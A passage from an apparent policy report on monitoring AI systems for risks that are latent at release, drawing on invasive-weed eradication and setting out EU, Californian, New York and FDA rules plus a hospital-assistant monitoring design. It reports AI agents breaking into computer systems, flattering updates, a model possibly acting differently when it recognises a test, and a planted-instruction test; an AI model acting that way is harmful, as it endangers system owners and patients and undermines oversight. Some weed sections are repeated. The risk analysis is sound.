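Other conclusions carry over to AI systems because they rest on probability theory rather than biology. A harmless record under one set of conditions is weak evidence of harmlessness under different conditions, and a search that would probably miss something cannot show that it is absent.

Claims about causes fall between the two. An unchanged system could in principle become harmful when its surroundings change, but whether AI systems do so is a question of fact. The hospital models, the weaker safeguards in long conversations and the Claude incidents all show that it happens. This evidence comes from AI systems themselves and does not depend on the comparison with water fleas.

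### Is the analogy worth keeping?

The comparison may seem unnecessary if the logic needs no biology and the numbers do not transfer. It could also do harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that metaphors influence which policies people prefer, and warns that they can limit understanding. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that metaphors for AI now shape regulation and public trust. It lists "survival of the fittest" among phrases that have obscured power relations or suggested more precision than they had. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), policymakers often succeed by adapting established frameworks, but faulty metaphors for AI have led to contradictory policies.

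The metaphor of an invasive species is flawed because an AI system, unlike a python, has a manufacturer. Calling the system an invader suggests that it spreads by itself, which draws attention away from the company that released it, earns money from it and, if it is hosted, can switch it off. The metaphor also suggests remedies such as eradication and bounties when an order to withdraw the product might be enough. Someone who takes the 40-year average literally might also demand decades of observation for a model that its developer will replace within a year or two.

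The best reply comes from Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, a comparison that critics often reject because the two fields are so different. Hatz found that many uses of the comparison did not require close similarity. Nuclear history supplied concepts and examples of failed policies, and it made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI was useful.

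Nuclear history is also a weaker guide because, as Hatz acknowledges, it happened only once, so nobody can check what would have followed from different choices. Invasion biologists can study thousands of introductions, including many species that reached several regions. This allowed ecologists to test their beliefs and find that some were wrong, as happened when Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed the New Zealand weeds.

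The problem with herbarium records is a useful warning for anyone studying AI incidents. If reports of harm suddenly increase after two quiet years, investigators should check whether use or reporting increased before they look for a trigger. This advice applies whether or not AI systems resemble introduced species. Hendrycks's forecast, however, depends on AI agents evolving under competition much as organisms do, and evidence about plants cannot establish that.

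## What do current rules and company practice require?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026).

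Prompt reporting helps only after someone has discovered a harm. For latent risks, four questions matter about any rule or company policy: whether it requires anyone to look for risks that nobody named at release, whether it states which changes require a new assessment, how long records must be kept, and who must be told about an incident and how soon.

### No agreed schedule for monitoring

No standard answer exists to the second question. Rao and colleagues surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), through three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

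- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure stays reliable
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
- whether it complies with the law
- what large-scale effects it has on people

Participants left open how often to monitor. They asked whether "continuous" monitoring means monitoring without interruption, and whether monitoring should follow a fixed schedule or respond to events. One reviewed paper raises the questions of what should trigger a re-evaluation and when a developer may stop re-evaluating a model.

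The survey also lists long-term tracking as a difficulty, because it needs extra logging and a long period of observation. The survey reports practitioners' views and did not measure which schedules work. It is not binding.

Other guidance does little to fill the gap. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. Their review leaves out monitoring, recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable.

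### When the European rules apply

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most detailed legal duties, with separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The first group includes systems that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The second group consists of the most advanced models, such as those behind the leading chatbots.

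Article 72 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter IX*) requires "post-market monitoring" of high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter for agents that behave differently in groups.

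These duties have little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 72 itself was not postponed, but it has nothing to apply to until the section defining high-risk systems takes effect.

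The original Act required the Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

Another provision, which matters more for latent risk, exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their designs later change significantly. New units of the same model can stay on sale under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs do not change. The exemption will still cover many systems that could lose accuracy without a design change, as the hospital models described earlier did.

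According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or they can comply in another way. The Code's safety chapter is for providers covered by the systemic-risk rules, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of them.

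### Do the rules require a search for unnamed risks?

The Code comes closest. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other risks from the model that could be systemic, using information from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses, including those that involve similar models. A company therefore can't ignore a risk just because it first appeared in a competitor's product. Botanists similarly use a plant's record abroad to judge it at home.

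The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate further risks that their monitoring data reveal. This would help with harm that has already begun unnoticed, but much less with a risk whose trigger has not yet occurred.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require them to look for less severe harms.

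Companies' own policies are weakest on finding previously unknown kinds of risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on finding unknown kinds of risk. Most frameworks concentrate on risk categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

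The scores measure companies' written promises rather than their practice, so a company that searches widely without promising to do so would score badly. The scoring also involves judgment, and the benchmark comes from a proposal by some members of the same research group. Still, harms do occur outside the fixed categories. OpenAI's release checks for GPT-4o missed flattery, which belonged to none of them.

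### What change forces a new assessment?

The fullest answer to this question is in the European Commission's Code, which requires signatories to run quick evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Signatories can define these points by time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, who has access to the model, the computing power available while it runs, or the tools and permissions it has. Changes in several of these have already made AI systems more capable, such as the higher token limit in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

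If the quick evaluations, monitoring or incidents raise concerns, the company must widen its assessment or repeat it in full. The Code also requires the company to send the AI Office an updated report when a model's capabilities or uses change enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Companies must provide an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each company must review its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, its safeguards are becoming less effective.

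Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points, so two companies could follow the Code with very different tests. The Code's examples do not include the number of agents running together, although a company could add it.

Most other rules focus on changes to the product. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. If a hospital stops recording some of the vital signs a model relies on, it has not modified the model, so that change alone would not require a new assessment. Monitoring under Article 72 might reveal the resulting errors.

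The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Because AI models may need frequent updates, the FDA also accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the planned updates, their risks and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application.

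Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new machines if the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed test set. This handles deliberate updates well, because the company must decide what counts as an acceptable result before it sees one. But if hospitals buy new scanners and the company does not retrain, the plan requires nothing. The FDA can order follow-up studies of particular devices, but it has no general rule requiring manufacturers to keep measuring the accuracy of an unchanged model. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not yet settled on an approach.

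Leading AI companies have moved away from numerical triggers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* reported that Anthropic ran full tests after either six months of fine-tuning or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that also counts better methods. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, instead relies on risk reports published every three to six months.

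OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models and significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones. When the company lets customers fine-tune a model or publishes its weights, for example, it must reassess the model unless the earlier reports still reasonably apply. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for another assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

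Outsiders can check a numerical rule more easily, but it can miss small changes with large effects. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile with fine-tuning far too brief to approach a fourfold increase. Under a six-month rule, the flattering GPT-4o update would also have gone untested unless something else had triggered a test. Words such as "meaningful" and "material" can cover these cases, but the company decides whether a change qualifies. Stelling and colleagues found such discretion throughout the frameworks, as well as revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation.

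### How long must records last?

Retention periods differ most between documents about a system and logs of what it did. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a harm first appears two years after release, investigators should still be able to read how the provider designed and tested the system, but the logs from its first 18 months may have been deleted.

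The Code also requires companies to keep documentation about a model for ten years and records of serious incidents for at least five years. In California, a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. FDA rules require manufacturers to keep their files on an adverse event for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

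Most of these periods protect records that someone already considered important, but finding the origin of a hidden problem may require records that seemed worthless at the time. At Lake Mendota, researchers could date the water fleas' arrival partly because a monitoring programme had kept samples that nobody had counted. Anthropic could likewise search past transcripts for further break-ins only because it still had the transcripts. The Code's preamble warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company notices an incident.

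Storing conversations for longer increases the risk to users' privacy. People discuss their health and relationships with chatbots, and stored conversations are a target for thieves. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. A rule requiring companies to keep every conversation for ten years might cause more harm than it helped detect.

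### Who must be told, and how soon?

For high-risk systems, *Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets reporting deadlines based on the incident's severity. Before informing the authorities, providers also may not alter the system in ways that could hide the cause. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the law requires reports "without undue delay". The Code adds specific deadlines.

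New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from 1 January 2027, has a shorter standard deadline than California's law. The main deadlines are:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Latest time for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authority or the EU AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
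| California, SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | State AI oversight office | 72 hours |
| FDA, device manufacturers | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |

Reporting deadlines generally run from when the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so short deadlines achieve little unless the company must also look for incidents. A company that checks its agents' logs once a year could report a break-in 11 months after it happened and still meet a 72-hour deadline.

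The Medicare breach shows a second weakness. At least 63 days passed between the end of June and the beginning of September, more than four times California's standard limit. But SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in with minor direct effects probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to tell an office in California, not the government whose portal its agent had entered.

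The European rules would not have closed this gap either. The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might cover such an attack, but the report would go to the AI Office, not the victim. Data breach laws usually require whoever holds the data to report a breach, but a victim that has not noticed a break-in cannot report it. When an agent can reach computers anywhere in the world, requiring the developer to inform its home regulator may leave the victim unaware.

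Incident rules also fit sudden events better than gradual decline. A doctor may notice and complain when a stroke detector misses a patient, but if a hospital model slowly becomes less accurate, each missed patient looks like an ordinary error, and there may be no single event to report. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because separate medical device rules cover injuries and deaths.

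### Would wider duties be worth their cost?

Critics of wider duties can argue that paperwork uses money that could go to testing. They can point to the EU, which justified the postponement partly by a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected". Participants in the NIST workshops similarly reported that monitoring agents on long tasks is expensive and that qualified staff are hard to find. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a simple field study.

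A duty to report everything could also overwhelm the authorities. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million uses a day and gives one harmful answer in every 100,000. That would produce 100 reports a day. If each takes an official an hour to read, about a dozen officials would work full time on one product, and they could easily miss a rare warning of something worse.

Frequent reassessment may be equally wasteful. Suppose a full assessment costs $200,000 and monthly assessments have a 1% chance each year of catching a latent risk before it does harm. They would cost $2.4 million a year, so they would pay for themselves only if the harm they prevent would cost more than $240 million. If two assessments a year, each after an important change, had the same chance of catching the risk, that figure would fall to $40 million. Cost is therefore a strong argument against testing by the calendar alone, but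 a weaker one against testing when conditions change.

Some evidence suggests that broad searches find little. Anthropic scanned its transcripts and found no further case as severe as the known break-ins, whereas a single exercise designed around the conditions of those incidents provoked severely harmful actions in most runs with Mythos 5. The scan was still useful because it reduced the chance that other serious break-ins had gone unnoticed, but the exercise revealed far more about the model.

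In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. If they are right, enforcing known precautions might prevent more harm than an open-ended search for new risks. This is also a reason not to rely on voluntary policies, since companies had those methods and did not always use them.

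Nobody has shown that wider duties would achieve little. The EU delayed mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This would have raised the cost of almost any rule, and it is not evidence that monitoring fails to find problems. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best existing commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore make much stronger promises, but nobody has measured how much harm those promises would prevent or what it would cost to keep them all at once.

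The cost also varies greatly between duties. A developer could spend any amount of money searching for unknown risks, and keeping logs for years requires storage and protection. Once a developer knows that an agent has broken into someone's computer system, telling the owner costs very little and allows them to check what was taken and fix the vulnerability.

California may provide better figures. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without identifying the companies. The law covers only the most serious incidents, so a summary with few or no entries would reveal little about break-ins like the one in Australia.

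Across the 90 programmes still running, the area infested at the start had no detectable effect on progress. Programmes did worse when staff kept finding new infestations or did not revisit known ones. In 15 of the 21 abandoned programmes, staff had misjudged how far the weed had spread. In one of those 15, which targeted butterfly bush, staff found 131 new infestations in four years.

The success rates of 50.9% and 4 in 111 differ so much partly because Howell included everything one agency attempted, whereas Pluess and colleagues gathered campaigns from publications and from pest managers, who may remember successes better. Their collection also includes greenhouses, where eradication is easier. None of these studies proves that acting quickly causes success, since a weed still confined to a small area may just spread slowly. But they support starting early, provided managers first find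 out how far the problem extends and then keep checking.

Suppose a region has 100 quiet populations, five of which will eventually become harmful, and each eradication attempt costs $50,000 and works half the time. Treating all 100 costs $5 million and prevents 2.5 outbreaks on average. Now suppose the populations are ranked by risk, and the top 20 include three of the harmful five. Treating those 20 costs $1 million and prevents 1.5 outbreaks on average. If an outbreak does $2 million of damage, treating all 100 breaks even, while treating the top 20 saves a net $2 million. Treating all 100 is the better policy if an outbreak does more than $4 million of damage.

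Rankings can also exclude sleeper populations. In *Prioritising weed species based on their ability to impact on biodiversity*, Downey, Scanlon and Hosking cut a list of 1,665 introduced plants in New South Wales to 340 by dropping species that were not known to be invasive, grew in only a few places or were not weeds of natural areas. These criteria suit a ranking of present threats, but they could exclude a sleeper population because it may not yet be known to be invasive and may grow in only a few places.

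Results also depend on how managers choose which incursions to tackle. Dodd, Ainsworth and colleagues (2017) found that choosing among 50 hypothetical weed incursions by cost-efficiency gave a return about 25% higher than choosing by risk score alone. Howell likewise suspects that New Zealand would have achieved more with fewer, better-coordinated programmes.

A reasonable compromise is to apply cheap precautions, such as keeping records and checking a few random samples, to everything and reserve expensive tests for the highest-ranked risks. This works only if managers can act on a mistake later. Crooks's position is much stronger when a release is irreversible.

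## How should monitoring be designed for risks that are latent at release?

Reporting rules apply once someone has noticed a harm. Monitoring for latent risks costs money before there is anything to report, so whether it is justified depends on how much an early start is worth. Some of the best evidence on this comes from attempts to eradicate weeds.

### Does acting early work?

Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) assessed 53 infestations of 18 weed species over 28 years. *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites their estimates that the chance of eradication was about 50% for infestations of 0.1 to 1 hectare and about 25% for those of 100 to 1,000 hectares. Howell (2012), in *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, cites their finding that managers eradicated a third of the infestations of 1 to 100 hectares.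 Each rate is probably based on few cases, since the study covered only 53 infestations.

Later studies mostly agree that larger infestations are harder to eradicate. Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026), in *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, resurveyed 279 treated infestations in a national park near Los Angeles. The weeds had declined at about 86% of the sites, but park staff had eradicated them at only 23%, and the chance of eradication fell as the starting size and density rose. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, examined 173 campaigns against weeds, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. Campaigns succeeded more often if they began within four years of detection and before the infestation had grown too large.

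Howell's own results are less encouraging. Of the 111 weed eradication programmes that New Zealand's Department of Conservation began between 1998 and 2004, only four had cleared every known infestation by 2008. All four had started with less than a hectare of weeds, but many equally small programmes had not succeeded. Across the 90 programmes still running, the starting area had no detectable effect on progress. Programmes did worse when staff kept finding new infestations or failed to revisit the known ones. In 15 of the 21 abandoned programmes, staff had misjudged how far the weed had spread. In one of these, against butterfly bush, staff found 131 new infestations in four years.

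The success rates of 50.9% and 4 in 111 differ so much partly because Howell included everything one agency attempted, whereas Pluess and colleagues gathered campaigns from publications and pest managers, who may report successes more readily. Their collection also includes greenhouses, where eradication is easier. None of these studies proves that acting quickly causes success, since a weed that still covers a small area may just spread slowly. But they support starting early, provided that managers find out how far the problem extends and then keep checking.

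### How much searching is worthwhile?

Searching less saves money now, but it gives an invader more time to spread, which raises the cost of damage and control. *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* models this trade-off. Hauser and McCarthy (2009), in *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, modelled how to divide search effort among sites that differ in the chance that an invader is there, the benefit of finding it and the ease of detecting it. They found that sites should be searched intensively where an invader is likely to be present and the benefit of finding it is large, but that the best investment does not rise in proportion to these factors.

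A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a weed is present at a site with probability *P*, that missing it costs an extra *B*, and that a search costing *x* misses it with probability e^(−λ*x*), where λ measures how easy it is to find. The expected total cost is

x + PBe^(−λx)

This is lowest at *x* = ln(λ*PB*)/λ if λ*PB* is greater than 1. Otherwise the cheapest choice is not to search.

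| Chance the weed is present | Extra cost if missed | Chance that $1,000 of searching finds it | Best spending on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 39% | $3,200 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | 39% | $7,800 |
| 1% | $100,000 | 39% | $0 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 63% | $2,300 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 5% | $0 |

When the stakes are ten times higher, the best amount to spend on searching only slightly more than doubles, because each further search is less likely to find something new. The last row describes a weed so hard to find that searching for it is not worth the money. Managers would do better to develop a more sensitive method, or to limit the weed's spread without knowing exactly where it is. Similarly, if people reading an AI system's output would rarely recognise a certain fault, the developer should test for it directly or limit the damage it could do.

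### Every quiet population, or only the most dangerous?

Crooks wanted managers to assume that any invader could do harm. In *A Framework for Prioritizing Sleeper Weeds for Eradication*, Cunningham, Barry and colleagues (2004) instead offer a way to choose which sleeper weeds to eradicate, based on potential impact, cost and feasibility.

Whether to treat every quiet population or only those ranked as riskiest depends on how much damage an outbreak does. Suppose a region has 100 quiet populations, five of which will eventually become harmful, and each eradication attempt costs $50,000 and works half the time. Treating all 100 costs $5 million and prevents 2.5 outbreaks on average. If the 20 populations ranked as riskiest include three of the five, treating only those 20 costs $1 million and prevents 1.5 outbreaks on average. If an outbreak does $2 million of damage, treating all 100 breaks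 even, while treating the 20 saves a net $2 million. Treating all 100 is better only if an outbreak does more than $4 million of damage.

Rankings can also exclude sleeper populations from the start. Downey, Scanlon and Hosking, in *Prioritising weed species based on their ability to impact on biodiversity*, cut a list of 1,665 introduced plants in New South Wales to 340. They dropped species that were not known to be invasive, grew in only a few places or were not environmental weeds. These criteria make sense for ranking present threats, but a plant whose trigger has not yet occurred could easily fail them.

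Results also depend on how the risks are ranked. Dodd, Ainsworth and colleagues (2017) found that choosing among 50 hypothetical weed incursions by cost-efficiency gave a return about 25% higher than choosing by risk score alone. Howell likewise suspects that New Zealand would have achieved more with fewer, better-coordinated programmes.

A reasonable compromise is to apply precautions that take little effort to everything, such as keeping records and checking a few random samples, and to reserve more demanding tests for the highest-ranked risks. This works only if managers can still act when the ranking turns out to be wrong. If a release is irreversible, Crooks's position is much stronger.

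### List each risk and what holds it back

A hypothetical hospital with 12 wards sends 200 patients home each day. An AI assistant reads each patient's notes and drafts a discharge summary, the letter to the family doctor that records what happened and which medicines to continue. A hospital doctor corrects and signs it. After a year without serious harm, the hospital plans to let the assistant order medicines and tests. All the figures for this hospital are invented to show the scale of the work.

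A year of safe summaries is little evidence that the assistant's orders would be safe, because it could not place orders during that year. The hospital therefore begins by listing what could go wrong and, for each risk, what currently prevents it.

| Latent risk | What holds it back | Sign of change | What forces a retest | Response if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor signs a summary with a wrong dose | Doctors read the drafts carefully | Share of planted errors that doctors catch | Below 90% over three months | Doctors confirm each medicine separately |
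| The assistant guesses a medicine that is missing from the notes | Only 5% of patients' notes lack a medicine list | Share of notes without a list | 10% or more | The assistant leaves that part blank |
| The assistant obeys an instruction in a letter from outside | It cannot place orders | A request to give it new tools | Any new tool, before it goes live | The hospital withholds the tool |
| A dangerous order reaches a patient unchecked | Pharmacists read every order | A plan to automate the pharmacy | Before the two systems connect | Pharmacists keep reading every order |

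This step is for lags that end because the system or its surroundings change. If nobody can say what prevents a particular harm, that harm may already be happening, and the hospital should look for it immediately.

The evidence for such lists is mixed. O'Uhuru and colleagues searched for likely sleepers and produced a list short enough to act on, but it is too early to know how well they chose. Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse of advanced AI as immature, because a system's capabilities depend on its context, its instructions, and the tools and other systems connected to it.

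No list of risks will be complete, so the hospital also needs some checks that are not aimed at any listed risk. *Designing cost-efficient surveillance for early detection and control of multiple biological invaders* (2014) evaluates a comparable approach, a network of traps in New Zealand for many kinds of wood-boring insects and bark beetles at once. It concludes that the network, although costly, could find new pests earlier and make eradication more likely. This result comes from a model, and traps catch only the kinds of insect they attract.

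Suppose a pharmacist needs six minutes to check a draft and has two hours a day, enough for 20 drafts. Serious errors occur in 2% of drafts for patients without a medicine list and in 0.1% of the rest. If the pharmacist checks the 10 drafts a day for patients without a list and 10 others at random, they will find a serious error about every five days in the first group and about every 100 days in the second.

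The random checks can catch faults that nobody foresaw. Suppose such a fault ruins two drafts a day, both for patients with complete lists. The first group of checks would never find it, but the random checks would have about a 95% chance of including a ruined draft within four weeks.

### Choose signs that people can measure

A useful warning sign changes before patients are harmed. The share of notes without a medicine list is one candidate, because it measures a change in the assistant's surroundings and takes almost no effort to count. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs were associated with worse predictions, which supports this choice. The study did not test whether a hospital that tracked missing inputs would have protected more patients.

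Doctors' attention is harder to measure. The hospital could plant 20 errors a month in real drafts and have a pharmacist hold each letter until the error is corrected. Doctors would know about the planted errors but not which drafts contain them. If they catch 18 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 54 of 60 over three months, the range narrows to about 80% to 96%. A sudden lapse could still go unnoticed for weeks.

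Frequent measurements produce false alarms. If the hospital checks each of the 12 wards every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will have about 31 a year. Staff may start to ignore that many. The hospital can keep the alarms sensitive if each one first leads to a small review, such as a pharmacist reading 50 extra drafts in five hours, and only a confirmed problem leads to a full retest.

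### Decide in advance what forces a retest

A year without harm makes people more willing to accept a small change without testing it. Writing down which changes require a retest guards against this. The list should include changes to the assistant, such as a new model version, new instructions or a new tool, and changes at the hospital, such as a new patient group.

The hospital can base its retest limits on expected harm. With 5% of medicine lists missing, the error rates above imply about 0.39 serious errors a day in the drafts, before doctors correct them. With 10% missing, there would be about 0.58 a day, or about 50% more. If the hospital considers that increase unacceptable, 10% is a sensible limit. It should also retest once a year even if nothing has reached a limit, because several small changes can add up.

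OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before release but had no specific test for flattery, which shows that requiring a retest is not enough. The hospital should therefore write down both which change requires a retest and which test to run.

### Test under the conditions that are coming

Tests for a latent risk should recreate the conditions that could make it harmful, because repeating last year's test will not reveal a risk that was latent last year. For example, before a hospital lets an AI assistant place real orders, it can connect the assistant to a copy of the ordering system that cannot reach the pharmacy. The hospital then gives the assistant 300 cases in which a letter from outside the hospital contains an instruction, such as to double the dose of a blood thinner. If the assistant would obey in 1% of such cases, there is about a 5% chance that it obeys in none of the 300 tests.

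Conditions can also matter in combination. For example, missing medicine lists may become dangerous only once doctors stop reading carefully. The four conditions in the table make six pairs, so testing each pair with 300 cases takes 1,800 cases. That is too many for hospital staff to read, and Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. A practical choice is to have software compare each order with the correct one and have people check every mismatch and a sample of the matches.

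The exercise that Anthropic built after the Claude break-ins is good evidence for this step. The break-ins also show why staff must verify that the copy is cut off from the pharmacy. The cases should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

### Keep records that allow a search backwards

Records help with harm that is already under way but unnoticed. For each draft, the hospital needs a record of the model version, the instructions and tools, what the assistant read, what it wrote and what the doctor changed. It should also keep old versions runnable, so that investigators can tell whether an update caused a fault.

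Suppose a pharmacist discovers that last year's version dropped a medicine from one draft in 5,000. The hospital produced 73,000 drafts that year, so about 15 patients received an incomplete letter unless their doctors noticed the omission. With full records, staff can search for these patients and call them. If the hospital kept only a random 5% of the records, there is about an even chance that they include none of these patients.

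Searching past records can also come too late to prevent harm. At Lake Mendota, stored samples and sediment helped explain the outbreak only after it had happened.

Complete records also put patients' privacy at risk. The hospital already stores the medical notes, so its log can point to the version the assistant read instead of copying it. The hospital could also record everyone who opens the logs. It could keep full logs for two years, then delete all but a random sample and the history of changes. Deletion would protect privacy but make faults older than two years much harder to trace.

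Howell's results suggest two habits after staff discover a fault. They should find out how far it extends before declaring it fixed, since misjudging the extent was the most common problem in the abandoned weed programmes. They should also keep checking afterwards, since more than 97% of weed relapses came within three years after a site was first recorded as clear. That period is specific to those weeds, but the hospital can recheck for old faults by adding every past failure to its tests and running them on each new version.

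### Widen use in steps

Starting on a single ward reduces harms that depend on how many orders the assistant places. When it covers the whole hospital, the assistant will place 600 orders a day, or 50 per ward. If one order in 5,000 is dangerous, it will place a dangerous order about every eight days across the hospital, compared with every 100 days on a single ward.

But a limited start is a poor way to find such a fault. A month on one ward has a 26% chance of producing at least one dangerous order. For a 95% chance, the hospital needs about 15,000 orders, which would take one ward 300 days.

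The hospital can get these numbers sooner if the assistant first writes orders that nobody carries out, while doctors place their own as usual. Across 12 wards, the assistant can write 15,000 trial orders in 25 days without putting any patient at risk. If 4% of them differ from the doctors' orders, staff have 24 differences a day to review, which takes two hours at five minutes each. Staff will miss mistakes that the doctor also makes. They also cannot see how the assistant responds to the results of its own orders, such as whether it repeats a test because the first result is late. After the trial, the hospital moves to real orders on one ward, then three, then all 12.

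Each step should add new conditions as well as more orders. The hospital can learn little from a surgical ward in July about how an assistant will perform with elderly patients during a winter flu outbreak. If several assistants can exchange messages, the hospital should also increase their number gradually, as Crawley and Tanaka propose for agents in general.

### Keep a tested way to withdraw

Withdrawal limits the damage from any risk that the other steps miss. A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as OpenAI did when it reversed its GPT-4o update, but a hospital that uses the model also has to keep working without it.

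Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a summary alone and five to correct a draft from the assistant. Switching the assistant off then adds about 33 hours of work a day, or roughly four extra doctors' shifts. If the hospital has no plan to cover them, managers will hesitate to switch it off when they should. A drill without the assistant on one ward every few months would show whether younger doctors can still write a summary unaided.

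Switching off the assistant does not cancel the orders it has already placed. Staff need a list of orders still in progress and someone to review them. They should also be able to remove just the ordering tool, because managers will be more willing to take a small step when the evidence is weak.

The whole design is practical for this hospital because it takes about 1,200 hours a year, a tenth of the 12,000 or so that the assistant saves. Daily checks take 730 of those hours, false alarms about 155, and four 80-hour retests another 320. A clinic with 10 discharges a day would save only about 600 hours a year, and the retests would take more than half of them. Small clinics would need to share tests with others or rely on the developer's, which may not reflect local conditions.

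### When the weights are public

Most of this design assumes that someone can observe the system and switch it off. The developer of a model with published weights cannot do either for copies that other people run, and what it knows about them depends on what users choose to report. If people report 2% of harmful events, the developer has a 13% chance of receiving no reports after 100 such events.

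More testing therefore has to happen before release. The developer can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, remove its safeguards, connect it to powerful tools and give it far more computing time, since outsiders will be able to do all of this. Betley and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a published model on a narrow task and found that it misbehaved broadly. But a developer cannot try every dataset, and later tools may add abilities that nobody could test at release.

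A developer that offers a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights can still withdraw the model during that period. The developer will learn about faults in ordinary use, but little about what people will do once they can alter the weights.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still test its own copy with new tools and fine-tuning methods. It can also examine altered versions that others publish, and warn users when it finds a fault. But only users who follow the developer's announcements will see a warning, and someone who altered the model to misuse it will ignore it. If the possible harm is severe, this is a good reason to follow Crooks and not publish the weights until the evidence is strong.

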